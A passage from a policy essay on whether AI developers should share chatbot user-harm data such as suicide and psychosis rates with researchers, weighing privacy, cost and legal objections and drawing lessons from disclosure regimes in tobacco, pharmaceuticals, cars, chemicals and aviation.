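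Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI publishes research on extreme risks. In the same essay, Steven Adler recalls pushback when he tried to publish work that drew attention to these risks, while Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, says the company publishes most of its research on them. Both could be right, because Gao also suggests that his experience may not be typical.

The share of users in crisis has little value as a trade secret. Knowing it would not help a competitor such as Google build a better chatbot, except perhaps by prompting it to improve its safeguards. A company that claims a figure is commercially sensitive should be able to explain to a neutral reviewer how a competitor would use it.

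### The cost of answering requests

Researchers could easily send a large developer more requests than its staff could answer. Suppose it accepted 200 requests a year, and each took two weeks of an engineer's time and one week of a privacy reviewer's. That would be 600 weeks of work, enough for about 13 full-time employees. At $500,000 each, they would cost $6.5 million a year. OpenAI expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation, so that cost would be about 3% of what it would spend in an average year.

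Software costs are probably smaller. If a model cost $0.50 per million tokens (the word fragments it processes), using it to classify a million conversations averaging 2,000 tokens each would cost $1,000.

For a startup with 30 employees, the same 200 requests would take up almost half the staff. The objection is therefore quite strong for small developers and weak for large ones. An independent panel could rank the requests, and publishing a few standard figures every month would make many of them unnecessary.

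Writing up internal research also takes time. An Anthropic researcher quoted anonymously in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that teams often weigh the effort of publishing research against how useful it would be to others. This probably explains why many minor results go unpublished, but not why a company doesn't publish a figure it already calculates for its own staff.

### The risk that partial data mislead

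OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning is easy to misread. It can sound alarming when converted to 1.2 million people, or reassuring next to a US government survey in which about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey covers a year instead of a week and asks people directly, while OpenAI counts only what users reveal to ChatGPT.

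Opponents in a lawsuit have even less reason to read the data fairly. In the copyright case, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it. The court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026 and the plaintiffs withdrew the study, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. A developer might reasonably expect someone to misuse its safety data in the same way.

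Most misreadings of company data come from missing information, such as how the company defined a case, how often its detector is wrong or what happened in earlier months. A company that withholds this information and then warns that its figures are easy to misread is partly responsible for the problem. Companies also seem less worried about misreading when a partial figure flatters them. OpenAI published that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though an average reveals little about the teenagers at greatest risk.

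The argument does support a short delay. If an early analysis suggested that a new model had doubled the rate of delusions, the company should first check whether its detector had changed. It could set a deadline, say 60 days, and then publish the result and state any remaining uncertainty. If the apparent rise looked dangerous, it should warn users sooner.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

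In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is not too burdensome. Companies therefore often argue that a required disclosure is controversial or a matter of opinion.

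In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a state requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It also ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their designs could harm children, even though those assessments would have gone to the attorney general and not the public. A law that made AI developers give their opinion on whether chatbots harm teenagers could be challenged on the same grounds.

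xAI used a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law violated its freedom of speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. This was a preliminary decision, so it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

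The Supreme Court may soon have a chance to say more. Meta has asked it to review a Washington State law on disclosing political advertising, and in October 2026, with that request pending, a state judge paused an order requiring Meta's "full compliance," according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for counts instead of opinions. A rule that required developers to report how many users had explicitly stated a plan for suicide would be easier to defend than one that required them to report how much harm their chatbots did. A count of users who showed "possible signs of psychosis" falls somewhere in between, because someone has to decide what qualifies as a sign. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company's right to refuse mandatory disclosure is not a reason to refuse to share data voluntarily.

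### Ways to share data without giving it away

Several fields already let researchers study sensitive records without publishing them. In the FDA's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers convert their records to a common format. The agency sends each of them the same program, and they run it on their own computers and return the results. AI developers could do this with a shared definition of, say, a conversation about suicidal planning. The transcripts would stay with the companies, which would remove most of the privacy and security objections and most of the worry about trade secrets. If all developers took part, it would also reduce the risk that the most open company looked the most dangerous. Companies would still bear the cost, and researchers would still have to trust each company to run the program on complete data.

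Even totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many users in a town the software flagged for psychosis, and then how many of those were not nurses. If the answers are 12 and 11, the software flagged exactly one nurse. A company can prevent this by adding a small random number to each answer. Differential privacy, the standard version of this method, guarantees for every possible result that

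probability of the result with your data ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the result without your data

and the same with the two sides swapped. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including your chats can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If each user counts only once, the company can achieve this with noise that stays within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 560,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless, which is the purpose.

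Adding noise to published statistics removes most of the remaining privacy objection. However, the privacy guarantee weakens with every answer. After 100 questions at ε = 0.1, the total ε could reach 10, and *e*^10 is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions. Noise also can't correct a detector that flags the wrong people or make a transcript safe to publish.

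UK Biobank's volunteers consented to let vetted researchers study their health data. A similar panel of chatbot users would answer Techdirt's complaint that nobody asked the users, but not the concern about other people mentioned in their chats. EU law already gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Vetting can keep out people with no legitimate purpose, but it can't guarantee that an approved researcher will follow the rules, as Kogan's case shows. UK Biobank used to let researchers download data, but now has them work on its own online platform, which makes copying harder.

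In a secure room, physical or virtual, researchers can read individual records but can't take them away, and staff check any notes or tables before they leave. OpenAI wanted the Times's lawyers to read its logs this way. A secure room removes most of the risk of theft and much of the concern about trade secrets, but a stranger still reads the conversation. That intrusion is justified mainly for questions that can't be answered reliably with software, such as whether a user seems manic. A university or public agency should run the room, since a company that checked the notes could remove findings it disliked.

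All of these designs require the company to be able to read what users write, except a panel of volunteers who supply their own chats. OpenAI says it is developing encryption that could make ChatGPT conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, with automated systems to detect safety problems. This would improve privacy, but it could end most research on logs. If OpenAI goes ahead, it should design the automated systems to also produce noisy counts for researchers.

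### Raw logs and aggregate figures

Most of the reasons are much stronger against handing over raw logs than against publishing aggregate figures, meaning counts, rates and averages.

| Reason | Does it justify refusing raw logs? | Does it justify refusing aggregate figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes for publication or unsupervised copies, less so for a secure room | Only for very small groups |
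| Legal risk of sharing | Yes, if the company promised users it wouldn't share | Rarely |
| Security | Yes, where logs show working attacks or how to evade safeguards | Only if they point attackers to a weakness, and until it is fixed |
| Trade secrets | Yes, unless strict limits on use apply | For some commercial breakdowns, but not rates of harm |
| Cost | Yes for small developers | For large numbers of custom requests, but not a few routine figures |
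| Misreading | No, if qualified researchers get a representative sample | For a short delay |
| Free speech | Only against legal compulsion | Only against legal compulsion, and less for counts than for opinions |

OpenAI's October 2025 distress figures are a useful test of the last column. There is no public sign that publishing them identified a user, helped an attacker or revealed a trade secret. Publishing monthly updates with the detector's error rates would raise few new concerns. If a large developer refuses to do even that, privacy and security are unlikely to be the reasons, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is a more plausible one.

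## Forced disclosure in tobacco, medicines, cars and chemicals

Makers of cigarettes, drugs, cars and chemicals also kept evidence of harm to themselves until courts and legislatures made them release some of it. Outsiders then found dangers they would otherwise have found much later or not at all. But mandated disclosure, a legal duty to report information to a regulator, researchers or the public, often failed, usually because companies reported late or left things out and faced little penalty.

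### Tobacco research and the industry's documents

In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar caused tumors in mice, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. A month later they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for a lot of ordinary science. It also ran "special projects" that the industry's lawyers picked, often to find scientists who could testify for the companies.

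Lawyers influenced research inside the companies too. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson suggested removing some biological studies from the files as "deadwood" and shipping them abroad. Outsiders know this because Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, secretly copied thousands of pages. Many of them reached Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, in 1994.

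Lawsuits produced far more documents. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the industry the same year and obtained about 35 million pages through discovery. The companies claimed attorney-client privilege over many of them, but in 1998 the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 of the disputed documents. He relied largely on the crime-fraud exception, which courts have since argued over in Meta's case. Settlements that year with Minnesota and then with 46 other states required the companies to put their documents on public websites. Glantz's university copied them into a free, searchable library that now holds more than 14 million documents.

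Some of these documents contain results that would have been useful to scientists decades earlier. In the 1980s Philip Morris tested the smoke that drifts off a cigarette between puffs, which makes up most secondhand smoke. In 2005 Glantz and Suzaynn Schick published an analysis of the company's unpublished reports. Gram for gram, the drifting smoke was about four times as toxic to rats that inhaled it as the smoke that smokers draw in. The US surgeon general had already concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, but because of the delay, regulators lacked this strong evidence while they were deciding where to ban smoking.

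Researchers have drawn on the documents in more than a thousand publications. The number of people who stopped smoking because of the documents is much harder to estimate. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to under 12% in 2022, but the companies also raised prices by about 45 cents a pack right after the settlement with the 46 states, and many cities banned smoking indoors.

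### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

Drug companies have long had to send the FDA the results of all mid- and late-stage trials of a drug they want to sell, but until recently they could choose which results to publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

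The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published with results that largely matched the FDA's assessment. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen positive results in 94% of them (48 of 51), while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive (38 of 74). The drugs looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

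Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. A public register avoids both problems because it does not depend on an editor finding the result interesting.

### From Paxil to Avandia

On June 2, 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had withheld trials in which Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and teenagers, and in some cases seemed more likely than a placebo to cause suicidal thoughts. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* describes the suit as the first to contend that suppressing negative trial results is illegal. The suit cited a 1998 memo about how to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit the commercial damage.

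GSK had a partial defense. The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that the company had given the FDA the results of all its pediatric trials and had presented the available negative ones at medical conferences. But a family doctor who relied on journals probably didn't know about the negative results, and could prescribe Paxil to children even though the FDA had not approved it for them.

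GSK settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The terms, in the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, were more important than the money:

- GSK would post a summary of every trial it had sponsored that ended after December 27, 2000, and of older trials that would matter to a doctor's judgment.
- Each summary would follow a fixed template, and most new ones were due within ten months of a trial's end.
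- The company's chief legal officer would certify compliance every year for ten years, and the attorney general could ask for the underlying documents at random.
- Researchers could see full reports and data only at GSK's "sole discretion."

GSK had announced its register 16 days after Spitzer sued, in response to the suit and before any order. The settlement made the promise specific and hard to abandon. Keeping it also took little work. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, the first batch covered 65 trials and occupied 30 employees for a month, or about two weeks of one person's time per trial.

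Those 65 trials concerned Avandia, a diabetes drug that earned $3.2 billion in 2006, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. At that rate, GSK sold $2.5 million worth of it about every seven hours.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, combined 42 trials to examine whether Avandia (rosiglitazone) caused heart attacks. They found 35 of the trials through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Patients on Avandia had 86 heart attacks, compared with 72 among comparison patients. The odds ratio was 1.43, meaning that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with an increase as small as 3% or as large as 98%.

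The totals alone would have suggested that Avandia was safe. The raw heart attack rate was 0.55% among the 15,560 patients on Avandia and 0.59% among the 12,283 in the comparison groups. But one of the longest trials, in which patients had years to have a heart attack, had twice as many comparison patients as Avandia patients, and this raised the overall comparison rate. Nissen and Wolski avoided this distortion by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results. A developer that published only an overall crisis rate for each version of its chatbot could mislead readers in the same way if, for example, its heaviest users were mostly on the older version.

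GSK already knew of the possible risk. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, writes that even the small studies before approval had shown more heart problems on the drug, though not significantly more, and that GSK pooled its trials in 2005 because the World Health Organization insisted. Krall (2007), a senior GSK executive, confirmed in *Cardiovascular safety of rosiglitazone* that the company's analyses in 2005 and 2006 had also suggested more heart problems, but stressed that the results depended heavily on the methods and on which trials were pooled. GSK had sent regulators an analysis in 2006, so, as with Paxil, regulators had the warning before most doctors did.

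The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the drug raised the risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. The agency added its strongest warning that year and severely restricted the drug in 2010.

Krall's caution turned out to be reasonable. A 4,447-patient trial demanded by European regulators found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays. Its result for heart attacks alone was inconclusive. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports a hazard ratio (similar to an odds ratio, but accounting for timing) of 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43, so the trial didn't rule it out. Duke University researchers rechecked the trial at the FDA's request and confirmed its findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse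 event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013.

Outsiders eventually got the records of individual patients. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) analyzed 33 trials with 21,156 patients and found that Avandia (rosiglitazone) raised the odds of heart failure by 54%. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17, which could be due to chance. The study also compared the patient records with GSK's public summaries for 29 trials, and the records showed more heart attacks in 26 of them.

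The summaries were therefore good enough to raise an alarm but not to settle the question, as Nissen and Wolski said at the time. They asked GSK to give its data to an independent academic center. If GSK had done so in 2007, patients might have had a clearer answer more than a decade sooner, and some might have stayed on a drug that suited them.

*GSK's Avandia and Heart Attacks*, by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, suggests that the information about Avandia might never have come out without the Paxil suit. That is probably too strong, because regulators already had GSK's analysis and a large trial was under way. But Spitzer's suit very likely made the public debate happen sooner, even though the trials that started the debate had nothing to do with Paxil. The people who negotiated the antidepressant settlement could not have known that its main use would be to study heart attacks.

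### How many trials obey the reporting law

In 2007 Congress required companies and researchers to post the results of most drug trials on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's end. Detailed rules took full effect in January 2018.

Companies comply well when they want FDA approval. Before the law, only 10% of the trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs had results on the website, compared with all 41 of the trials that the law covered, according to *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*.

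The journals improved less. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effects fell by about half. Vilazodone accounts for most of the remaining exaggeration. Journals published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones.

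Compliance is much worse across all the trials the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, called it "poor, and not improving." Of more than 4,000 trials, 41% had results reported on time and 64% had results reported at all, according to InSight+ (2020). The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results posted. That may be a slight improvement, though the two counts used different methods.

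The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA has not imposed any in the last five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). In March 2026 the agency instead sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. If the results of each trial were a year overdue, the maximum fines would total about $11 billion. By April the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). It sent letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

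Some companies surely suppress unfavorable trial results, and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blames them for missing results, but French figures suggest that neglect matters at least as much. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that 69% of private trials completed in France in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public ones. Public hospitals have no share price to protect, and probably report less because they have fewer staff whose job is to file results.

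The FDA also orders companies to study some drugs further after approval, and accounts differ on how well this works. *Study*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory staff, reports that companies completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of studies behind schedule. Both can be true, since a study that finishes four years late still counts as complete, but patients take the drug without the study's results in the meantime.

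### Cars and automated driving

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed. US regulators eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths. Ford had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia and other countries a year before the recall. It did not tell US regulators, and the law did not require it to. In 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, had noticed a pattern of 21 tire failures and emailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about it, but the agency did not open an investigation.

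Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. Carmakers must now tell NHTSA about foreign safety recalls within five working days. Larger ones also send the agency quarterly counts of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs, sorted by model and type of part. NHTSA publishes the death and injury claims but keeps most of the complaint and warranty figures confidential.

Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of these reports over 11 years, and in 2015 it paid $70 million in penalties. General Motors' ignition switches could slip while a car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the recall came about ten years after the company knew of the problem, and 124 people died. In this case NHTSA had part of the evidence. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating after 29 complaints, four fatal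 crashes and 14 technical reports about airbags that didn't open, but a review panel saw no clear trend and declined. More reporting would not have helped much unless the agency had also been readier to act on it.

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, as well as the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. They had to report the worst crashes within a day of learning of them and send an update within ten days. In about the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank companies. Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers often learned of a crash only if the customer complained.

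A company that monitored its products closely therefore looked worse than one that didn't. The same could happen to OpenAI, which has published a list of misbehaving agents. The order also did not require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven, so readers could not calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Waymo has published its mileage voluntarily, which lets outsiders calculate a rate for its robotaxis. Companies could also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, and Tesla routinely did.

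The most serious known breach of the order came from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise staff played video of the crash for officials without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate.

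California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The fines were small compared with that spending, but the suspension immediately took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads.

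### The Toxics Release Inventory and PFOA

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law requires many US industrial plants to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but it does not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant.

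Companies reacted strongly to the publicity alone. In 1988, before the public had seen any figures, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. The economist James Hamilton later calculated that companies named in the first figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of their release in June 1989. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list throughout fell by about 46%.

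The true fall was probably smaller. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a plant that uses slightly less than the threshold amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it. Lori Bennear estimated that such thresholds could explain up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the reported declines in lead and nitric acid didn't match. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some releases anyway. Publicity very likely cut pollution, but nobody knows by how much.

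The inventory covered only the chemicals on its list. Companies did not have to report PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, or related chemicals until the 2020 reporting year. A separate law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, already required companies to tell the EPA promptly about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but each company had to decide what counted as substantial.

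In 1981 DuPont had evidence that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and it did not tell the EPA. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont plant, found internal documents about PFOA through discovery and sent many of them to the agency in 2001. DuPont settled with the EPA in 2005 for $16.5 million, about three days of its profit that year. The settlement consisted of a $10.25 million fine and $6.25 million for environmental projects, and the EPA called it the largest administrative penalty in its history.

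Many companies besides DuPont held back studies. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to companies that searched their files for evidence they should already have reported. They turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. This suggests that the earlier duty to report had worked badly, and that lower penalties can be an effective way to get companies to disclose what they withheld.

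A lawsuit by the plant's neighbors contributed more to science than the fine did. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for a health study, and the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists to run it. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. The epidemiologists combined these with DuPont's records of past emissions to estimate how much PFOA each person had taken in and when. By 2012 they had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed in advance that, in the neighbors' later suits, it would not dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the epidemiologists linked to it. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company that had taken over the plant, settled about 3,550 of those suits for $671 million.

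### What made disclosure work

A standard format helped only if it recorded the data researchers needed. GSK's template let two outsiders combine dozens of trials without asking the company's permission, but it didn't show when each patient had a heart attack, which would have allowed a more powerful analysis. A template for chatbots should include the model version and the details outsiders need to check a published rate, such as the detector's error rates.

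Reports need a named recipient with a duty to read them, but having only one is risky. The FDA had the Paxil and Avandia results, and NHTSA had Boyden's email. In each case the public would have been better off if someone else could have examined the same evidence. Cruise's omission, by contrast, came to light within weeks because two agencies compared what they knew. A regulator can see confidential details that the public can't, while outside researchers can pursue questions that the regulator misses or would prefer to avoid.

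Fines were less effective than the threat of losing something the company needed soon. Drug companies posted every result for trials behind a new approval, while other sponsors ignored a theoretical fine of $10,000 a day. A regulator with no approval or permit to withhold would have to rely on fines, and their effect would depend heavily on whether companies expected it to collect them.

Compliance with disclosure rules can also become routine. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A chatbot developer could likewise file a complete and accurate report every month on suicide and psychosis while a new kind of harm went unmeasured. An open question on the form about what else worried the company's researchers that month would partly close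 this gap. But the company's lawyers could edit the answer, so confidential reporting by staff, as in aviation, might produce more honest answers.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Omissions in these industries usually came to light because someone outside the company had a separate record. The FDA had its own files on antidepressants, the EPA had air monitors, and a car crash leaves wreckage, injuries and often a police report. A delusional conversation may leave no trace outside the company except in the user's own account. Users who donate their logs can supply part of that record, but only for their own conversations.

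Chatbots also change much faster than medicines. Avandia was the same molecule in 2007 as in 1999, so old trials still applied to the pill doctors were prescribing. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, two months after launching GPT-5. If it had followed GSK's ten-month deadline, it would have published its findings about the August version long after most people had stopped using it. Monthly figures would be more useful, even if rougher.

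Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, so there were results for the 2007 law to make public. A law that only made AI developers publish their mental health studies might produce very little, because they could choose not to run any. The Toxics Release Inventory is a better precedent, because a plant must report an estimate even if it would not otherwise have made one. A similar duty for large AI developers would specify which harms they must estimate and require them to publish the results each month. However, signs of mania are harder to define than pounds of lead, and developers, unlike factories, would have to protect the privacy of their users.

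Smoking was also easier to study without company data than chatbot use is. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed 709 hospital patients with lung cancer and 709 without it, and found that those with cancer were more likely to have smoked and had smoked more heavily. Psychiatrists could interview patients with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use in the same way, and this would be well worth doing. But the results would be harder to interpret, because someone in the early stages of psychosis may well start talking to a chatbot all night. Few people could have taken up smoking because of lung cancer, which usually takes decades to develop.

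To separate the two, researchers would need to know when the heavy use began and what the user was writing at the time. Patients in a crisis may not remember this accurately, and their families may never have known. Scientists who studied PFOA faced a similar problem, because people could not report how much of the chemical had been in their drinking water in, for example, 1985. They solved it with DuPont's emission records. A study of psychosis could use chat logs in the same way, if patients consented and developers had kept the logs.

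## Confidential reporting and candor in aviation and medicine

Governments can also learn more about dangers by making it less risky to admit them. Since the 1970s, US regulators have waived penalties for many pilots who report their own mistakes, and a 2005 law keeps many hospital safety reports out of court. Some hospitals now tell patients about errors and offer compensation before anyone sues.

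### How a pilot reports a mistake

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude. Nobody gets hurt, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may never find out. The pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as can a controller, a mechanic or anyone else. NASA, the space agency, runs the system so that the regulator doesn't handle the raw reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

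1. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. These reports keep their names.
2. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the pilot and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Until then, staff can contact the pilot with questions.
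3. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA passes urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes findings from the reports.

The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the past five years and have filed the report within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to file in case the FAA finds out about the mistake.

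Like the Human Line Project's stories about chatbots, the reports help identify hazards but are a poor way to count them. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect weak signals and form hypotheses. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

### Pooled flight data

Airlines also share flight data. Aircraft record their speed, altitude and many other measurements throughout a flight, whether or not anyone chooses to report. Since 2007, a program called ASIAS has combined these recordings with airline employees' voluntary reports and other sources, after removing names.

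Airlines were wary of this because the public can request documents that a federal agency holds. FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022) explains that airlines would not let the agency take flight data off their premises. The rule lets the FAA promise to keep such information from the public. In October 2026, the agency extended this protection to certain safety information from industry groups (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

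Pooling safety data can uncover problems that one airline might miss. Many aircraft have a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says voluntary reports revealed that the warnings sometimes sounded when there was no danger, so pilots were starting to discount them. Analysts found what triggered the false warnings, and reports of them fell after the industry made changes.

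The rule doesn't protect the reports from disclosure in lawsuits. After a Comair jet crash killed 49 people in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, plaintiffs asked for employees' voluntary safety reports. Comair predicted that the reporting program would "wither and die" if it had to hand them over. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) reports that the court refused to apply the privilege for self-critical analysis, ordered disclosure under a confidentiality order, and told Comair to take its argument to the FAA or Congress.

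Comair's prediction looks wrong. ASIAS had voluntary data covering 95% of US airline operations by 2013, according to the audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, and 99% by 2020, according to a second audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021). Employees may have become less candid in what they wrote, which these percentages don't measure. Still, the case is evidence that companies will share safety data without complete protection from lawsuits.

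### What the accident record shows

The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint government and industry safety team, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Pooled data can't explain much of that fall, because ASIAS, the program that pools it, began only in 2007. Voluntary reports may have contributed earlier, since the safety team used them, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better aircraft.

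Later improvements are even harder to attribute. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a safety program works. If airlines averaged one fatal accident every two years, a five-year period would still pass without one about 8% of the time by chance. Almost every airline takes part, so there is also no comparison group. The fall in false ground warnings is more convincing evidence than the accident rate because it followed a specific change.

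On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that before the crash, people had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some described helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, as the Army crew did that night.

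Position data showed many more encounters than the reports did, but the number depended heavily on how an encounter was defined. One system recorded 390 a month in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another recorded 5.6 a month within 500 feet. Even if every report had concerned an encounter within 500 feet, the reports would have covered only about a quarter of those encounters.

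NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* blames the FAA in part for failing to review the available data regularly, and lists poor data sharing as a contributing factor. It recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. The 2013 audit found that confidentiality agreements kept FAA inspectors from using pooled data to oversee airlines, and the 2021 audit found that inspectors still had no access to national trends.

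More openness might not have prevented the collision, because the FAA had also failed to act on proposals from a helicopter safety group. But a public count would have let people outside the agency ask why it had not acted.

### Protected reports in medicine

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals stronger protection than airlines have. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that studies reports from many providers. Plaintiffs then can't obtain this material through discovery or use it in court, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record, so a hospital can't keep a chart from plaintiffs by sending a copy to the organization.

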